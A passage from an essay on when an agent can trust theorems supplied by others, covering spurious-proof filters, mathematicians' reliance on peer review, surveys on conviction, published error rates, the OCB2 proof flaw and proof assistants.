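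Benson-Tilsen mentions a stricter filter that does work in Slepnev's example. The agent accepts only theorems about *every* program that could stand in its place, such as "any program that takes action 2 gets 10". The supplier can't prove a version of X for every program, because a program that always takes action 2 is a counterexample. One commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes a related approach that leaves the agent's own program out of its proof system, and says this works by restoring a clean boundary between the agent and the rest of the world.

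In the twin case, a theorem about every program that could be in the agent's place treats the twin's choice as fixed, because most of those programs differ from the twin's. The agent can learn from such a theorem that it should match the twin, but not that the twin will make the same choice it does. The filter therefore blocks the spurious proof that the twin takes the $5, but it also blocks the sound argument that if the agent takes the $10, the twin will too.

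## How mathematicians rely on published results

Frederick Almgren spent over a decade writing his proof of a basic theorem about surfaces of least area. The proof is 1,728 pages long and appeared in print only in 2000. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes another mathematician, Thomas Hales, who asks how to become confident enough of the theorem to cite it. Hales would feel fortunate to get through the proof in a year, and wonders whether the reputations of the author and editors are enough.

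Hales has a copy of the proof and the training to follow it, so the only obstacle is the effort of checking it. Geist and colleagues know mathematicians who reprove even classical results before relying on them, and many others who treat published theorems as black boxes. A paper that uses black boxes is only as reliable as the refereeing of the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and so on. This chain ends with people who worked out proofs, unlike the endless line of thesis advisors, but an error can enter at any link.

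### Trust, transferable proofs and computers

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people can know things by trusting the work of others. Roughly, if you have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe a claim, you have good reason to believe it too. This resembles the step from "PA proves A" to A, but it concerns good reasons in general instead of proofs in one formal system, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly block it. On Hardwig's view, Hales can know Almgren's theorem without reading the proof.

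Mathematicians ask for more than this before they publish an argument as a proof. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, proposes that a proof must be *transferable*, meaning a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The Miller–Rabin test for primes doesn't meet this requirement, because a reader who sees that a number passed with certain bases still has to trust that the author picked them at random.

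This is a weak objection to the test, since a reader with a computer can rerun it with new bases. Don Fallis, whose earlier papers had prompted Easwaran's, replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the benefits of transferability don't explain why mathematicians reject such proofs completely.

Hardwig and Easwaran disagree less than they seem to. Easwaran's requirement applies to what a community publishes, and a solitary mathematician would not need it. Easwaran also accepts that mathematicians rely on expert testimony informally, for instance when deciding what to work on.

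Philosophers disagree about proofs that nobody can read through. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the *four-colour theorem*, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, and that running the program was an experiment. Tyler Burge disagreed. *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays, explains his distinction between justification, which requires a person to be able to cite reasons, and *entitlement*, which doesn't. Duede and Davey side with Burge in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, arguing that because the program automated ordinary human reasoning, Appel and Haken gained the same kind of knowledge from it as from a proof on paper.

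Is the four-colour proof transferable? Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, give arguments both ways. The full proof, with every case written out, contains everything an expert would need. But Appel and Haken used a computer precisely because the proof was too long for anyone to check. (Tanswell and Berg are not entirely convinced of that. There were 1,482 configurations, and the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.)

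Burge and Hardwig also differ over suppliers with no track record. Hardwig's principle requires some reason to think that the supplier has good grounds. Burge allows a person to accept what seems to be a sincere, intelligible statement unless there is a reason to doubt it. Hardwig's principle would therefore require an agent to find out something about a stranger before using the stranger's theorem, and Burge's would not.

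The classification of finite simple groups is a problem for any account that requires a proof to be free of errors. Its proof fills more than 10,000 pages across many papers, and even mathematicians who worked on it expect it to contain mistakes. They still regard the theorem as proved because they believe the proof is fixable, meaning that experts could correct every error without substantial new mathematics. Readers who accept the classification therefore trust both the published text and the experts' ability to repair it.

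### How mathematicians decide what to believe

Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*. One said she would be "psychologically disabled" from using a theorem whose proof she couldn't follow, even if someone she respected immensely believed it. Others took the opposite view, and one simply assumed that a proof in a journal was correct.

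Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, report larger surveys, one of 118 active researchers and one of 54 mathematicians with experience as referees. Each item asked whether something was "not uncommon" for the respondent:

| Not uncommon for the respondent | Group | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing a proof is correct because a journal published it | 118 researchers | 72% | 12% |
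| Gaining confidence in a proof from the quality of the journal | 118 researchers | 67% | 17% |
| Being very confident in a journal's proof because a trusted author wrote it | 118 researchers | 83% | 7% |
| Being very confident, as a referee, because a trusted author wrote the proof | 54 referees | 39% | 41% |
| Accepting a doubtful step, as a referee, after trying well-chosen examples | 54 referees | 43% | 28% |

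These are self-reports, so they may be inaccurate, and "not uncommon" could mean only twice a year. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematicians accept only what they have verified.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, asked 190 mathematicians to rate an argument's persuasiveness from 0 to 100. The half who learned that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous mathematician, rated it more than 17 points higher on average than the others did. This argument was not a proof, and the name made no difference when the participants rated actual proofs.

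Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that authority matters only when a reader is already uncertain about an argument. A bounded agent should behave the same way, since a source's reputation can hardly raise a credence that is already near 1. But the proofs in the experiment were fairly simple, so the result doesn't show that readers ignore the author's name when a proof is as long as Almgren's.

Mathematicians also disagree about what counts as a proof. In another study that Weber and colleagues describe, 109 mathematicians judged an argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The argument swapped a limit and an integral, which is not always allowed, without justifying the step. Eighty of the mathematicians called the argument invalid and 29 called it valid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, but only 17% of the pure mathematicians did. When the researchers pointed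 out the gap, 24 of the 29 said that it did not make the argument invalid, so most of them had not simply overlooked it. This complicates transferability, because whether a proof convinces "a relevant expert" can depend on which expert reads it.

Some mathematicians find examples persuasive. Keith Weber gave 97 mathematicians one of two arguments that a certain sequence contains no perfect squares. One group read that a computer had found no squares among the first 10,000 terms. The other read that each of those terms leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4, which no square does. On average, the first group rated its argument 16 out of 100, and the second rated its argument 44. This difference makes sense because squares are rare, so a sequence could easily avoid them for a long time by chance, whereas 10,000 consecutive terms with the right remainders suggest a rule. Twenty-six of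 the 97 said that checking many examples had at some time convinced them of a claim in their own work.

### What referees check

In 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals, of whom 13 replied. Six said referees should check all the proofs in detail, and five said they should check some. On average the editors thought 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness, with 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones. Because so few editors replied, these percentages are little more than the impressions of a few experienced people.

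*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors, and about 100 technical referee reports. Journals usually ask only one referee to check a paper's correctness because the work takes so long. The interviewees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, though some had spent weeks. They worked out the structure of the argument, found the few places where it needed a new or difficult step, and studied those closely, but rarely read line by line.

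Mathematicians also considered who had written a paper. A referee may skim a routine part by someone with a good record, but read more closely when the same person moves into an unfamiliar field. Editors hold authors primarily responsible for correctness. One editor complained that some junior mathematicians wait for a journal to accept their theorem before they dare to use it themselves. If the author and the referee each rely on the other to check the hard step, it may go unchecked.

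Even careful readers sometimes settle their doubts without a proof. In a study of eight mathematicians checking short arguments, Weber counted 77 times when a reader was unsure of a step. Readers proved the step in 15 of these cases, sketched an informal argument in 33, and tried examples in 19.

Geist and colleagues measured how much referees agree with each other at conferences, where several people review each paper. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The one purely mathematical conference scored 0.78, while two journals in neuroscience and two conferences in information science averaged 0.13. But the referees were recommending whether to accept a paper, and might have agreed because they admired the same authors.

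Many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this by arguing that experts with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways. Suppose one proof in ten has a serious flaw, and each reader would find half of these flaws. If one reader finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 5%. If four readers find nothing, and their chances of missing a flaw are independent, it falls to 0.7%. But if they all study the same key passages, and half the flaws are elsewhere, the chance stays at about 5% however many people read the proof.

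### Confidence in a proof and in its steps

Suppose a mathematician has a one in a thousand chance of misjudging each step of a proof, and the conclusion depends on every step. After about 700 steps, at least one mistake is more likely than not. David Hume raised this problem in 1739, and it seems to imply that nobody should have much confidence in a long proof.

In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) suggest why mathematicians are confident in proofs even though any step could be wrong. Many proofs are networks of claims that support each other along several routes. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a single line of 20 steps fails about 18% of the time. If two independent lines of ten steps lead to the same conclusion, both fail less than 1% of the time. A conclusion can also support the claims behind it. For example, we already believe that 1 + 1 = 2,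 so proving it from a set of axioms makes us more confident in the axioms.

In their model, a reader believes or disbelieves each claim and keeps revising these judgements in the light of the claims linked to it. Each believed neighbour multiplies the odds of believing a claim by e^(2β), and each disbelieved neighbour divides them by the same amount. The number β measures how reliable the links are, and corresponds to an error rate per step of

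ε = 1 / (1 + e^(2β)).

An error rate of 1% gives a factor of 99. The reader starts with a mild bias towards believing each claim, at 75%.

Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq and on four human texts. With an error rate of 1% per step, belief in the final theorem ended above 99% for most of the Coq proofs, higher than confidence in a single step. Belief in the four-colour theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims, reached 98.9%. A single chain of that many steps would have about a 10⁻⁵⁴ chance of containing no errors. For Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, belief reached only 94.1%, partly because texts written for people omit some uses of common lemmas, so the network has fewer links.

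The effect depends on a balance between the two directions of support. If readers rely too heavily on how plausible a conclusion looks, doubts about it spread down through the network, and sound axioms can't correct them. Viteri and DeDeo stress that they are describing how people become confident, not whether they should be. A flawed proof with plausible consequences might produce the same certainty, and they had no collection of invalid proofs to test this on. An agent that accepts a theorem because mathematicians feel sure of it therefore still needs to know how often they are wrong.

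### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody knows what percentage of proofs are wrong. In *Reasons to be concerned*, Bernstein suggests asking people who call errors rare whether they mean that 20% of proofs are wrong or 40%, and what their evidence is.

In a 1972 article, Philip Davis recalled a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* saying, "somewhat in jest", that 50% of printed mathematics papers are flawed. Greiffenhagen quotes the article, and Weber and colleagues cite it as an estimate that half of published proofs contain errors.

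The best-known count of errors in published mathematics papers comes from *Errors in Proofs*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Lamport went through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews* and judged that exactly a third of the papers contained an incorrect statement that the author believed. He counted only errors that seemed serious and not easy to correct, and he knew of no other data. The papers were the ones Bergman, an unusually careful person, happened to review, not a random sample. Even with a random sample of 51, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

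Automated checking provides figures from larger samples, but their reliability is doubtful. The first version of *From Euler to Today* (2025) describes a system that reported errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems and 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis. The paper gives the total as "over 37,000" papers, but these two fields add up to 44,427, so either many papers belong to both or the figures are inconsistent. The error rates also depend on how often the system flags a correct argument or misses a wrong one.

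An agent that only wants to use a theorem needs to know what share of published theorems are false. This is probably much lower than the share with flawed proofs, because a theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a gap in it eleven years later. The theorem is true, so anyone who relied on it in the meantime would have been right, though only by luck.

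### A standard that was not secure

The encryption scheme OCB2 is a method of *authenticated encryption*, which is supposed both to hide a message and to reveal any tampering with it. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of its security, and it became an ISO standard. Bernstein records in a list of proof errors that in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out a mistake in the proof, concerning how OCB2 used one of its components, and presented practical attacks. An attacker who obtained the encryption of a single message, and knew most of its contents, could forge another message that the receiver would accept as genuine.

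The proof had been available for 14 years, then, and an international body had endorsed the scheme. Bernstein's list also includes a 2014 remark by the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky that helps explain how this can happen. He said that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments known to be correct.

### What a proof assistant changes

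A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its *kernel*, a fairly small part of the program, checks every step against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it or follow the argument, just as an agent that multiplies 83 by 97 itself doesn't have to trust a book that gives the product. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, so readers can see if the author assumed the hard part instead of proving it.

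The reader has to trust the kernel and the computer. The blog Shape of Code notes that one proof assistant has 83 bug reports in which it proved a false statement. A reader can easily reduce this risk by running the proof on another machine or through an independently written checker.

A mistake in the statement is harder to guard against, because the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Suppose someone defines a composite number as a product of two whole numbers and forgets to exclude 1. Lean will then accept a proof that 8,053 is composite, because it equals 1 × 8,053, although 8,053 is prime. A theorem may also have assumptions that contradict each other, so that it is true but never applies to anything. Or a symbol may not have its usual meaning. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

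A reader therefore has to check the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than checking the proof. A theorem about whole numbers may need only a few lines of reading, but one about Almgren's surfaces depends on layers of definitions. A shared library such as Mathlib helps, because many people have used its definitions and would probably have noticed any absurd consequences.

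Proof assistants are most useful when people can't see how a proof was produced. Duede and Davey argue that Burge's defence of computer proofs doesn't extend to modern AI models, because nobody can see whether a model is carrying out anything like human mathematical reasoning. They propose attaching a proof checker that does carry out such reasoning. Tanswell and Berg think that neither a computer nor a human check can turn a language model's output into properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. They worry that a model may not share human mathematicians' concepts. That is a good reason to examine a formal statement that a model has written, but a much weaker reason to doubt a kernel-checked proof of a statement that people have read and understood, since the check doesn't depend on the model's concepts.

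In 2026 AI systems were supplying machine-checked proofs for practical use. ShannonProver's agents, for example, wrote one for the security of ChaCha20-Poly1305, an authenticated encryption scheme like OCB2. The checker would have rejected an invalid step like the one in OCB2's proof, but users still have to confirm that the formal definition of security covers the attacks they fear. Specialists have also been quick to build on AI results in pure theory. Fortnow and Aaronson, for instance, immediately turned to what the proof of VP ≠ VNP meant for P versus NP.

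Other mathematicians have mixed feelings. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis is excited by what looks like a revolution, but also puzzled, worried and sad, and fears that the public's mistaken idea of mathematics now threatens the discipline's existence. The older surveys suggest that a supply of certified theorems would leave out the understanding that mathematicians get from reading proofs. Of the 118 researchers, 74% said that they sometimes read a published proof without checking it, to understand the mathematics better. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. The difference between correctness and epistemic value matters to a mathematician who hopes to prove the next theorem, though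 an agent that only needs to know whether 8,051 is prime can ignore it.
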